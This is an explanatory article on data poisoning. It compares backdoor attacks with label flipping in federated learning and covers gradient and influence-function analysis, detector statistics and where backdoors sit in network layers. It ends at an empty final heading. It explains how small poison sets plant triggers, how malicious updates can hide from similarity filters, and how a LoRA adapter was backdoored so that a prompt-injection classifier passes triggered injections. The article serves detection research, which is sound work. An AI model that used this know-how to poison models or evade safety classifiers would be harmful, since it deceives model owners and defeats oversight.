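# Why backdoor poisoning is harder to detect than label flipping, and how rare data and model size change the odds

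## What are label flipping and backdoor poisoning, and what does it mean to detect them?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts part of a machine-learning model's training data, and the model becomes faulty when its owner trains it in the usual way. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers poisoned a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language-processing systems.

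Label flipping changes the labels of training examples and leaves the inputs unchanged. Backdoor poisoning teaches a model to give a chosen output when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present, and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers tend to consider backdoors harder to detect. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) repeats the usual reason, which is that anyone who measures accuracy will notice an attack that lowers it, and a backdoor barely lowers it.

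### The two attacks

CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of photographs in ten classes, including dogs and cats, has 50,000 small training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. A label-flipping attacker might change the labels on the training pictures of dogs to "cat", which makes dog the source class and cat the target class. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) ran this attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*. When 40% of the participants in a shared training run relabelled their dogs as cats, the model stopped recognising dogs altogether, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Even label flipping, which is blunter than backdoor poisoning, can leave overall accuracy looking tolerable, but the damage is obvious when the results are broken down by class. Some studies use the term for a cruder attack that flips labels across all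 classes to make the whole model worse. NIST notes that this may require poisoning a large share of the data.

A backdoor attacker alters fewer pictures, adding a trigger such as a small white square to the corner of some dog pictures and labeling them "cat". Every other dog keeps its correct label, so the model learns to classify dogs correctly except when the square is present. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack with a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed limits when they carried a particular sticker. It lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images, so a buyer who tests such a model on held-out pictures finds nothing wrong. The attack also needs little data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used 250 poisoned images, a poison rate of about 0.5% on CIFAR-10. The resulting models gave the attacker's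 label to close to 90% of test images with the trigger and still scored 92–93% on ordinary ones, the same as a clean model.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022), in *FL-Defender*, point out that a backdoor can be viewed as a special case of label flipping, in which the attacker flips a label only if the pattern is present. This description fits the dogs with white squares, but not all backdoors. Some leave every label correct, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that an attacker can plant others by changing only the labels.

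Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs that get the output the attacker wants. These inputs are dogs with a white square for the backdoor and ordinary dogs for label flipping. The unpoisoned model of Tolpegin and colleagues mistook 200 of the 1,000 test dogs for cats, so a label-flipping attack that had no effect would still score 20%. Some studies don't use this measure for label flipping. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, reports success rates for its backdoors and loss of accuracy for its flipped labels, which makes the two hard to compare.

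### How poison enters a model

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. For each picture the network produces a probability for every class. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled class, so a confident wrong answer costs a lot. Training takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the parameters would have to move for the loss to rise fastest), takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this many thousands of times:

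new parameters = old parameters − step size × average gradient over the batch

The gradient is an average over examples, so each example influences how the parameters change. A dog labelled "cat" pushes the parameters towards classifying dogs as cats, while every correctly labelled dog pushes them the other way. In a backdoor attack, the dogs that the attacker leaves untouched still push the parameters in the right direction, which is why backdoors are thought to leave fainter traces.

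Much of the research on those traces comes from federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. The photos people take and everything they type, passwords included, would make useful training data, but nobody should want it all in one data centre. So the data stays put and the model travels. In each round a server sends the current model to a selection of clients. Each client trains it on local data and sends back an update, the change in parameters that its training produced. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data:

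new model = old model + Σ (n_k / n) × update_k

Here n_k is the number of examples that client k holds and n is the total over the participating clients.

The server receives only an update from each client, which lists one change for each parameter in the model. It never receives the pictures or labels, so it cannot check whether a client has labeled its dogs "cat". Nakada and colleagues stress that the server is not even told which classes a client holds. Updates can still leak some information about the data. McMahan and colleagues concede that for some simple language models, an update reveals exactly which words a user has typed. A defender who inspects updates relies on the same kind of leakage.

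### Where a defender can look

A defender can look for poison in the training examples, the updates, the finished weights or the model's behaviour. Each requires a different kind of access, and few defenders have all four kinds.

Inspecting the examples requires the dataset, which a federated server does not have, and in practice often a model trained on it. Tran and colleagues first train a network on the suspect data. They then take all pictures that share a label, say "cat", and record the network's internal representation of each, which is the activations in one of its later layers. If some of these pictures are dogs with white squares, the network has learned to amplify the square because it predicts the label so reliably. The representations of those dogs therefore lie far out along the direction in which the representations vary most. The defender deletes the pictures that lie farthest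 out and trains again. The same calculation on raw pixels failed in their tests, so the defender needs the trained network.

The server can compare the updates by size or direction and set aside those that stand out. It needs no data for this, but it must see each client's update separately, before averaging. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot compare updates. They may have only the weights, without the training data or history, but they can search the weights for outliers or other irregularities. Methods that do this often require training more models for comparison.

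Checking a model's behaviour requires the least access, since the defender only has to run the model. The simplest check is to run it on a test set. More ambitious checks search for an input pattern that reliably forces one output, or test how predictions change when inputs are altered. *STEP* (2026), a detector for backdoors in audio models, assumes the defender can query the model but sees only the predicted label. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) assumes slightly more access. The defender has the model but no clean or poisoned samples, and queries only the model's final part, reading the raw scores.

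"Harder to detect" is meaningful only if we specify where the detector looks, which detector it is and how often it raises false alarms. There is little dispute that backdoors are harder to detect on a test set. A model trained on flipped dog labels makes errors on ordinary dogs, while a backdoored model shows the attack only if the test images happen to include white squares. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found this pattern on two simple image collections, and *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) makes the same point about behaviour on honest clients' data. Neither result settles whether backdoors are also harder to detect in the model's weights. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, mentions that one attack, WaNet, is stealthy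 in the input images but conspicuous in the network's internal features, while the reverse holds for another, Adap-Blend. Only nine of the 183 papers report any measure of stealth, and most do not discuss how their defence affects a clean model, so the harm from a false alarm is often unreported.

### What the detection figures mean

Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and the defender picks a threshold above which to raise an alarm. Suppose a server receives four poisoned updates, which score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five honest ones, which score 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 5, the detector flags three of the four poisoned updates, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five honest ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm but lets a second poisoned update through. To catch all four, the defender would have to lower the threshold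 to just below 3, which would flag two of the five honest updates.

AUC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random poisoned case scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the poisoned update scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Even so, this detector can catch every poisoned update only by also flagging 40% of the clean ones. The attack success rate describes the final model's behaviour. If the server averages in the poisoned updates that the detector missed, and the final model labels 900 of 1,000 dogs with white squares as cats, the attack success rate is 90%, whatever the detector's AUC.

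Both rates also leave out how common poisoning is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the consequence for computer networks. The share of alarms that are real follows from Bayes' theorem:

share of real alarms = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where p is the proportion of malicious cases, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Let one client in a thousand be malicious, and let the detector catch every one of them with a false positive rate of 5%. Among 10,000 clients it flags the 10 attackers and about 500 honest participants. Roughly 2% of its alarms are real. Improving the true positive rate cannot help, as it is already perfect. To make even half the alarms genuine, the false positive rate would have to come down to 0.1%. Axelsson's own case was harsher: with two intrusions among 100,000 daily events,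 a perfect detector had to hold false alarms to about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that in federated learning across phones, an attacker who poisons data could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients, or one in a thousand. The earlier studies it reviewed had assumed 20–50%. Google's keyboard app has around a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of its clients would mean taking over 250 million phones. The paper is about attacks meant to lower accuracy, but a phone is just as hard to take over whatever the attacker's goal.

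The assumed share of attackers strongly affects how to interpret published results. FL-Defender's threat model allows up to 20% attackers, and at that level the detector with a 5% false positive rate looks excellent, with 83% of its alarms real. In a consortium of twenty hospitals, one malicious member makes up 5%, and about half the alarms would be real. On phones, the same detector is nearly useless for identifying attackers. A server might still discard every flagged update and accept losing 5% of the honest ones. This would do little harm if the losses were random, but they probably wouldn't be, because a detector that looks for unusual updates will tend to flag clients whose data is unusual.

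### Rare data, and three claims to test

Classes in real data are rarely as even in size as those in CIFAR-10. A tail class has few training examples and a head class has many. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, so a dataset with 5,000 cats and 50 dogs has a ratio of 100. A tail input is an input of a kind that rarely occurs, whatever its class. Even in a dataset with thousands of dogs, a dog photographed from below is a tail input, and so is a dog with a white square. In federated learning, data is IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's examples come from the same mix, and non-IID if honest clients hold different mixes of classes. Data on phones tends to be non-IID, since a cat owner's photographs are mostly of cats. Nakada and colleagues study the extreme case, in which groups of clients have no classes in common.

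Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer combined these ideas in 2022. Part of their evidence came from simulations with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and an image network of about 11 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Three claims from their analysis recur throughout the later literature. The first is that a backdoor disturbs a model's parameters less than label flipping does, because the attacker also trains on clean examples with correct labels. The second is that rare and unevenly spread data hides poisoning, because honest updates then differ so much from one another that a malicious one no longer stands out. The third is that larger models make the traces of poisoning harder to find, because the few parameter changes that matter to the attack are mixed in with millions of unrelated ones.

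## Why does label flipping usually leave a larger mark than a backdoor?

The effect of a false label on a network's last layer has an exact formula. The formula shows that label flipping leaves a larger mark than a backdoor in the first steps of training, and that much of the gap comes from the number of examples each attacker alters.

### The error at the output layer

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class. Neuron i multiplies the activations a of the layer before it by its own weights w_i, adds a bias b_i, and produces a raw score:

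o_i = w_i · a + b_i

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(o_i) / Σ_j exp(o_j)

Let y_i be 1 for the class on the label and 0 for every other class. If the label is class c, the loss is −log p_c. Substituting the softmax formula gives

L = −o_c + log Σ_j exp(o_j)

Now differentiate with respect to o_i. The first term contributes −1 if i is the labelled class and 0 otherwise, which is −y_i. The second contributes exp(o_i) / Σ_j exp(o_j), which is p_i. The error of neuron i is therefore

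δ_i = ∂L/∂o_i = p_i − y_i

and by the chain rule

gradient for b_i = δ_i

gradient for w_i = δ_i × a

The error is negative for the labelled class and positive for every other class, and it sums to zero across all classes. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a negative error raises a neuron's score for similar inputs and a positive error lowers it.

In the last layer, the label affects the gradients only through the error δ, because the activations depend on the picture and the earlier layers. If an attacker changes a label from "dog" to "cat", y_dog falls from 1 to 0 and y_cat rises from 0 to 1. Whatever the model predicted, the error rises at the dog neuron and falls at the cat neuron, each by exactly 1.

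### Opposing the honest clients

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer base their argument on this formula. A label flipper opposes the honest clients on every dog image it holds, and this conflict affects the weights and biases of the dog and cat neurons. A backdoor attacker does so only on dog images with a white square, so the researchers expect its attack to be harder to detect, even in the last layer.

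Suppose a client holds 100 dog pictures, and the current model gives each one a dog probability of 0.9 and a cat probability of 0.05. If the client is honest, the error for each picture is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 at the dog neuron and 0.05 at the cat neuron. If it relabels every picture as a cat, the errors become 0.9 at the dog neuron and 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 at the cat neuron. A backdoor attacker who adds the square to only ten pictures and relabels them as cats produces these larger errors on those ten and the honest errors on the other 90, provided the model does not yet react to the square.

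| What the client does with its 100 dogs | Summed error, dog neuron | Summed error, cat neuron | Departure from honest, per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels all of them "dog" | −10 | +5 | 0 |
| Labels all of them "cat" | +90 | −95 | 100 |
| Puts a square on ten and labels those "cat" | 0 | −5 | 10 |

The departure equals the number of false labels, as it must if each one shifts the error by 1. The departure would be the same with any other probabilities.

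Ten altered pictures are enough to cancel the other 90 completely at the dog neuron, because a false label on a picture the model was sure about produces an error of 0.9, against 0.1 for a correct label. The two attacks are also closer than the tenfold gap suggests if a filter compares only the direction of updates. In these two neurons alone, the label flipper's errors point about 160 degrees away from the honest ones, and the backdoor attacker's about 117 degrees. In a real update, the client's pictures of other classes would obscure both differences.

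### How much of the gap is sample count?

The comparison is uneven because the label flipper mislabeled 100 pictures and the backdoor attacker only ten. If a client flips ten labels and adds no square, its summed errors are (0, −5), the same as the backdoor attacker's. At the first training step, then, the whole gap in these errors comes from the number of false labels, not the type of attack.

Ten poisoned pictures achieve less in a label-flipping attack than in a backdoor attack. Ten unmarked dogs labelled "cat" contradict 90 similar dogs labelled "dog". If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, it minimises its loss by giving all of them a cat probability of 0.1, so it still classifies dogs as dogs. The summed errors then cancel, but each mislabelled dog keeps an error of 0.9 at the dog neuron however long training continues. The model can remove that error only by memorising the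 ten individual pictures, which has little effect on how it classifies other dogs. To change how the model classifies dogs in general, a label flipper has to outweigh the correct labels, which takes many flips.

The white square removes the contradiction between similar dog pictures with different labels. Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) explain in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* that the altered picture looks almost the same as the original but has a different label, so the model fits the trigger heavily to tell them apart. In the last layer, the square adds a component to the activations that clean dog pictures lack. If training raises the cat neuron's weights on that component, pictures with the square score as cats and clean dog pictures keep their old scores. According to Peng and colleagues, attacks of this kind usually need to poison less than 1% of the training set to succeed almost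 every time. They add that the strong link between trigger and label can itself make the attack detectable, for instance through abnormally large activations.

Once the model has learned the square, the attacker's update looks much more like an honest client's. Suppose the model now gives dogs with a square a dog probability of 0.02 and a cat probability of 0.95. The ten altered pictures contribute only +0.2 and −0.5, so the client's totals are −8.8 and +4.0, compared with −10 and +5 for an honest client. The difference has shrunk from 10 to about 1. Ten unmarked flips that the model has not memorised would still produce a difference of 10.

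In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) measured how independently a model can learn its ordinary task and the backdoor. They raised the weight β on the loss from poisoned examples from 0 to 1 and tracked the loss on clean test images and on images with the trigger. In sufficiently flexible classifiers, the loss on clean images stayed almost constant, even at high poison rates. In one of their networks, a ResNet18 fine-tuned for ten epochs on ten classes of photographs, raising the poison rate from 5% to 15% increased the attack success rate from 42% to 88%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 95.9% to 95.7%. This is what one would expect if the trigger resolves the conflict between poisoned and clean labels by letting the model tell the two kinds of example apart.

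### When the backdoor stands out

A client that labels all its dogs as cats has consistent data, so local training can teach its copy of the model to classify every dog as a cat. Its update still conflicts with those from the other clients, and the conflict returns every round. After the server averages the update with honest ones, the new global model recognises dogs again, and the attacker starts over with a departure of 100.

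The size of the mark a backdoor leaves depends on whether the global model retains the backdoor. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer qualify their own argument by noting that most clients are honest, so the model the attacker receives will probably still classify pictures with the trigger square correctly, especially in the early rounds. The attacker's gradients on those pictures should then stand out in both size and direction.

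By the error formula, a backdoor update is most conspicuous after the model has become confident about dogs but before it has learned the square. Before any training, a ten-class model gives every class a probability of about 0.1. An honest client's 100 dogs then produce errors of −90 for the dog class and +10 for the attacker's target class, while the backdoor attacker's produce −80 and 0. The departure is still 10, but it is small beside honest errors of that size. If averaging with honest updates keeps wiping out the backdoor, the departure should return in every round. If the backdoor takes hold, a server that samples updates only late in training misses the period when it is easiest to detect.

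### What remains in the trained model

A defender who has only the finished model needs to know how far the poisoned examples had moved its parameters by the end of training. Retraining without those examples would measure this shift but takes a lot of compute. Influence functions, a statistical tool, estimate the shift from the trained model and its training data.

Training ends, ideally, where the average gradient is zero. Replace one of the n training examples with an altered version, and the average changes by (g′ − g)/n, where g and g′ are the gradients of the original and altered examples. The parameters move until the rest of the data pushes back equally hard. How hard it pushes back depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions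 via Influence Functions*, give the result:

change in parameters ≈ −(1/n) × H⁻¹ × (g′ − g)

They note that it also covers changed labels. For a flipped label, g′ − g at the two output biases is the +1 and −1 derived above. For several alterations, the standard estimate adds up the individual effects, so m altered examples give

change in parameters ≈ −(m/n) × H⁻¹ × (average of g′ − g)

If the average gradient difference stays the same, the distance the parameters move is proportional to m/n, the fraction of training examples poisoned. Flipping the label of every dog in CIFAR-10 alters 5,000 of 50,000 examples, or 10%. Tran and colleagues' backdoor needed 250, or 0.5%. Based on sample count alone, the flipped labels should move the parameters twenty times as far as the backdoor.

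Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a summed estimate near zero may come from many weak effects or from large ones that cancel. If an attacker relabels some dogs as cats and equally many cats as dogs, the summed errors at the two classes' biases cancel exactly, but the weights still change because dogs and cats produce different activations. Flipping labels at random may therefore leave a smaller mark per false label than flipping them all one way.

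However, the other factor, H⁻¹, may make a backdoor move the parameters further per altered example than a flipped label does. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as the resistance of the other training points. A gradient has more influence in a direction where the data varies little, because moving the parameters that way barely raises the loss on other examples. In a direction with a tenth of the curvature, the same gradient moves the parameters ten times as far. Clean photographs rarely have a white square in the corner, so there is little resistance to changing how the model treats one. The effect on clean predictions stays small because the parameters move in a direction where clean images vary little.

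Cinà and colleagues saw movement of this kind in simple models. They tracked the length and direction of the weight vector as the poisoned examples counted for more in training. Linear classifiers needed larger weights to learn the backdoor, and in one trained to tell handwritten sevens from ones, the weights grew in the corner where the trigger was. More flexible classifiers learned the backdoor without a comparable increase. The measurements cover only models whose loss has a single minimum. They left the problem open for deep networks, where the effect of a weight depends on its layer.

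A rare feature can change predictions without having a conspicuous weight. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether each would be readmitted to hospital. The original data had 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the 21 who had not, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. Nobody had poisoned the labels, but the "child" feature worked much like a trigger, even though 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. Koh and Liang found the cause by using influence functions on one misjudged child, which ranked the four remaining training children as 30 to 40 times more influential than any other patient. That check requires the training data and an example of the failure, and a defender who does not know the trigger has no such example.

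### How far the estimate holds

The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the change is small. Logistic regression comes close to meeting these assumptions, and Koh and Liang found that the predicted effects closely matched the actual ones in that case. Deep networks violate the assumptions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that their Hessians lack the inverse, H⁻¹, that the formula requires. Researchers instead add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, or replace the Hessian with a better-behaved approximation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

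Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out where it goes wrong. They deleted single training examples from several networks, retrained from scratch, and compared the change in test loss with the estimate. On handwritten digits the correlation was −0.55 for a small fully connected network and 0.09 for a ResNet-20, so the estimate was useless as a forecast of retraining. Most of the mismatch came from three sources:

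- A network retrained from scratch can settle in a different minimum from the one it would reach if training continued from the current parameters.
- The constant added to the Hessian keeps the estimate close to the current parameters.
- Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so retraining also picks up the effects of training for longer.

The same estimates agreed well with the answer to a narrower question, which is how the parameters would change if the example lost its weight while the model stayed near its current parameters and kept its other predictions the same. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.81. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate this change accurately, but that people had been using them to estimate a different one.

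The effect of poisoning is also harder to estimate because it involves hundreds or thousands of examples at once. Bae and colleagues found that the error from treating the change as linear rises sharply as more examples are removed. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) found that predicted effects for large groups correlated surprisingly well with actual ones across a range of real datasets, even when the predicted sizes were far off. The paper also shows theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general. In 2026, Choi and colleagues similarly found that the estimate accurately ranked groups of up to 30% of the training data when tested against the narrower question. Its errors tended to be larger for groups whose members had more varied effects.

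*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) stresses that training twice on the same data can give two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the batches are random. A defender who compares a suspect model with a clean one has to distinguish the poison's effect from these random differences. So m/n is a reasonable guide to which of two similar attacks will move the parameters more, but a poor guide to how much more, and it is even less reliable when one attack uses a trigger and the other does not.

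### Detection at low poison rates

If fewer altered examples leave a fainter mark, detectors should do worse at low poison rates. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* tests this on trained image classifiers. Its detector, HTell, examines the head, the final part of the network, which turns internal features into class scores. For a backdoor to work, the target class must outscore every other class whenever the trigger is present. Training can do this by enlarging the weights of the target class's neuron, adjusting some of them, or raising the neuron's bias. Each change tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class.

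HTell looks for the enlarged region with random noise:

1. It runs some noise images through the network to find the rough range of the internal features.
2. It generates random feature vectors in that range and feeds them straight into the head.
3. It averages the probability that each class receives. A clean head should spread its answers fairly evenly, and a backdoored one should favour the target class.
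4. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, it flags the model and names that class as the target.

For one architecture, HTell replaces the average with a measure that gives more weight to a few very confident answers. Its thresholds were chosen using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, to catch as many backdoors as possible while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of clean models. On the main benchmark of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell caught 99.0% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the clean ones. However, the default poison rate was 10%, which on CIFAR-10 means 5,000 poisoned images.

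In a separate test, the researchers trained backdoored CIFAR-10 models at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, using eight patch triggers, two target classes and three sizes of ResNet. They tested the 48 models at each rate alongside 60 clean ones. They ran three other detectors on the same models. DQ looks for a class with unusually large average weights in the final layer. BARBIE runs a gradient-based search through the later layers, one class at a time. MM-BD searches for the largest margin by which each class's score can exceed the other classes' scores.

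| Detector | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 43 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 1 of 60 |
| DQ | 32 of 48 | 40 of 48 | 43 of 48 | 9 of 60 |
| BARBIE | 29 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 18 of 60 |
| MM-BD | 9 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 16 of 48 | 25 of 60 |

HTell and DQ, the two detectors that examine only the end of the network, both do worse as the poison rate falls. HTell catches only five fewer models out of 48 at the lowest rate than at the highest, and chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in eighteen. DQ catches 11 fewer, which is harder to attribute to chance. BARBIE instead catches slightly fewer models at the higher rates, and the losses are all among the two larger networks. Since it also flags 30% of clean models, its counts are weak evidence either way. MM-BD flags a larger share of clean models than of backdoored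 ones.

HTell made about a tenth fewer detections when the amount of poison was cut tenfold, a far smaller drop than might be expected if the mark were proportional to m/n. This is probably because the backdoors still worked. However few images taught the model its trigger, the head must still score the target class highest when the trigger appears, which limits how faint the trace in a finished model can be. The lowest rate in the test, 500 images, is twice what Tran and colleagues needed on the same dataset, so the test doesn't show how quickly detection falls off below that. The test also included no models trained on flipped labels. A head probe might well react to label flipping, since relabelling dogs as cats also raises the cat neuron's weights and bias.

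## Does a backdoor sit in only a few layers, and does that hide it?

HTell can work from the head alone because a backdoor has to leave some trace there. The rest of the backdoor may lie deeper in the network, and researchers often write that it occupies only a few layers. That can mean different things:

- A few layers are enough to carry the backdoor, so copying them from a poisoned model into a clean one makes the trigger work there too.
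- A few layers change most. Poisoning alters weights everywhere, but some much more than others.
- Only a few layers change at all, and the rest look as they would after clean training.

A filter that compares whole updates can struggle to detect a malicious one when most of its layers resemble those of honest updates. Suppose a network has ten layers whose updates all have the same length, and a malicious update matches the honest average in nine layers but points the opposite way in the tenth. The cosine similarity of the two updates is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. With one altered layer out of fifty, the similarity is 0.96, an angle of 16 degrees, although that layer is still 180 degrees off. Honest clients with different mixes of classes can easily differ by more than 16 degrees. A backdoor that changes all fifty layers when one would be enough is much harder to hide from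 this filter.

### Swapping layers and patching activations

Swapping layers between a clean model and a poisoned one shows whether a backdoor needs a given layer and whether that layer alone is enough to make the trigger work. The researcher trains a clean model, then trains a copy of it further on poisoned data. If putting one clean layer into the poisoned copy makes attack success collapse, the backdoor needs that layer. If putting the poisoned version of the layer into the clean model makes the trigger start to work, that layer is enough. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports both swaps in a five-layer image network. A single layer passed both tests, and swapping any other made little difference. In larger image networks, the paper reports a small set of such layers.

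One component can be enough to carry a backdoor without being necessary for it. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) studied a speech model built from an audio encoder, a language model and a connector between them. When only the encoder trained on poisoned data, a typewriter click triggered the attacker's transcription 95.9% of the time. When only the other two parts trained on poisoned data, the click still worked 91.0% of the time, so a defender who finds the encoder clean has learned little about the whole model. Which parts could carry a backdoor also depended on the task. The language model alone could not carry the transcription backdoor, but it carried one that changed the speaker's reported emotion 57.1% of the time.

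Activation patching leaves the weights alone and replaces the signals that pass through them. The researcher records a component's output in one run, inserts it into another run, and measures how the answer changes. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, define the effect as

effect = log p(answer, with the inserted signal) − log p(answer, without it)

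Lasnier and colleagues took the signals recorded from a prompt with the real trigger and inserted them into a run of the same model on a prompt with a lookalike phrase. Other researchers take the signals from a separate clean model, but Lasnier and colleagues object that this mixes the trigger's mechanism with everything else that poisoning changed.

Patching can also be inconclusive. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) examined a toy language model with 338,000 parameters. Its MLPs are the blocks that process each word position separately, and replacing the output of any one of them with an average disabled the backdoor. Patching the same model gave only weak evidence of which MLPs mattered.

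### A poisoned adapter, matrix by matrix

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured both how far the weights moved and which of them the backdoor relied on. The model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack an AI system. Lelle trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Each original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training adds a correction

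ΔW = B × A

where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. The number 16 is the adapter's rank, and it keeps the files small enough for people to share in large numbers on public hubs.

Lelle added 25 injection prompts to a clean training set of 546 prompts. Each was labelled harmless and began with the trigger, a citation of an internet standard. The classifier then labelled all 60 injection prompts in the test set harmless when they carried the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poison. The attack had no effect with ten poisoned examples, but its average success rate rose from 31% with 15 to 94% with 24.

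Each of the model's 28 layers has an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP. The adapter corrected four matrices in every attention block (query, key, value and output) and three in every MLP (gate, up and down), 196 in all. Lelle measured the size of each correction as

norm = √(sum of squared entries of ΔW) / √(number of inputs × number of outputs)

which is the root-mean-square change per weight. The table compares the averages for four clean adapters and for 30 adapters with 15 to 24 poisoned examples each.

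| Matrix | Clean norm (× 10⁻⁴) | Poisoned norm (× 10⁻⁴) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query (attention) | 1.643 | 1.657 | +0.87% |
| Key (attention) | 1.639 | 1.657 | +1.14% |
| Value (attention) | 1.707 | 1.714 | +0.40% |
| Output (attention) | 1.801 | 1.826 | +1.40% |
| Gate (MLP) | 2.850 | 2.933 | +2.91% |
| Up (MLP) | 2.221 | 2.279 | +2.61% |
| Down (MLP) | 1.645 | 1.676 | +1.87% |

All seven kinds of matrices grew, and the MLP matrices grew most. This fits the claim that some parts change more than others, but counts against the claim that only a few change at all. The averages cover all 28 layers, so they don't show how growth differed between layers.

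A correction can also change more than its growth in length suggests. If poisoning adds a component that is perpendicular to the clean correction and 24% as long, the total is only 2.8% longer, since √(1 + 0.24²) ≈ 1.028.

Some of the growth may be unrelated to the backdoor, because the clean adapters never trained on the trigger phrase. The experiments in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) used a stricter control, a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. With that control, two apparent detections turned out to be false.

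### Why the matrix that grows most is not the one that matters most

Lelle then patched the adapter whose training data included 25 poisoned examples, using signals from a clean adapter. Each patch covered one kind of matrix in four consecutive layers, which gives 25 overlapping windows. Without any patch, 22 of the 30 test injection prompts with the trigger (73%) got past the classifier.

| Patched output | Lowest attack success | Layers where it occurred | Windows with success below 30% |
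|---|---|---|---|
| Value (attention) | 14 of 30 | 20–23 | 0 of 25 |
| Gate (MLP) | 3 of 30 | 17–20 | 6 of 25 |
| Down (MLP) | 1 of 30 | 18–21 | 13 of 25 |

The gate matrix grew most under poisoning, yet patching the down matrix did more damage to the backdoor. An MLP of this kind computes

output = W_down × [ s(W_gate × x) ∘ (W_up × x) ]

where x is the input, s is a smooth switching function and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The gate values control how much of each up value passes. The down matrix turns the result into the block's output and adds it to the residual stream, the running total that all later layers read.

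One reason for the mismatch is that norm growth measures how far the weights moved, regardless of the input. The effect on a particular prompt is ΔW × x, so a large correction has little effect if the trigger's signal does not point in the directions the correction changed.

Where the patch is applied probably matters as much. Patching the gate's output leaves the poisoned up and down matrices active, while patching the down matrix's output overwrites everything the block contributes, including the effects of the poisoned gate and up matrices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the backdoor runs through the MLPs in the middle and later layers, roughly 14 to 25, but weak evidence that the down matrix's own weights store it. Swapping the weights of one matrix at a time would test whether they do.

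Attention was at a similar disadvantage because Lelle patched its value matrix but not its output matrix, which is the real counterpart of the down matrix. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) suggests that attention plays a larger role in other backdoored language models. Forcing a single head in a critical layer to spread its attention evenly cut attack success by 38–60%.

Lelle notes that the patching used only one clean and one poisoned adapter, so the ranking could change with another random seed. The experiment also shows only which layers the backdoor needs, because nobody moved those layers into a clean adapter to see whether they were enough to produce it. Patching any one of many different windows of layers could break the backdoor, as one would expect if the signal passes through a chain of layers.

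### A route through the network

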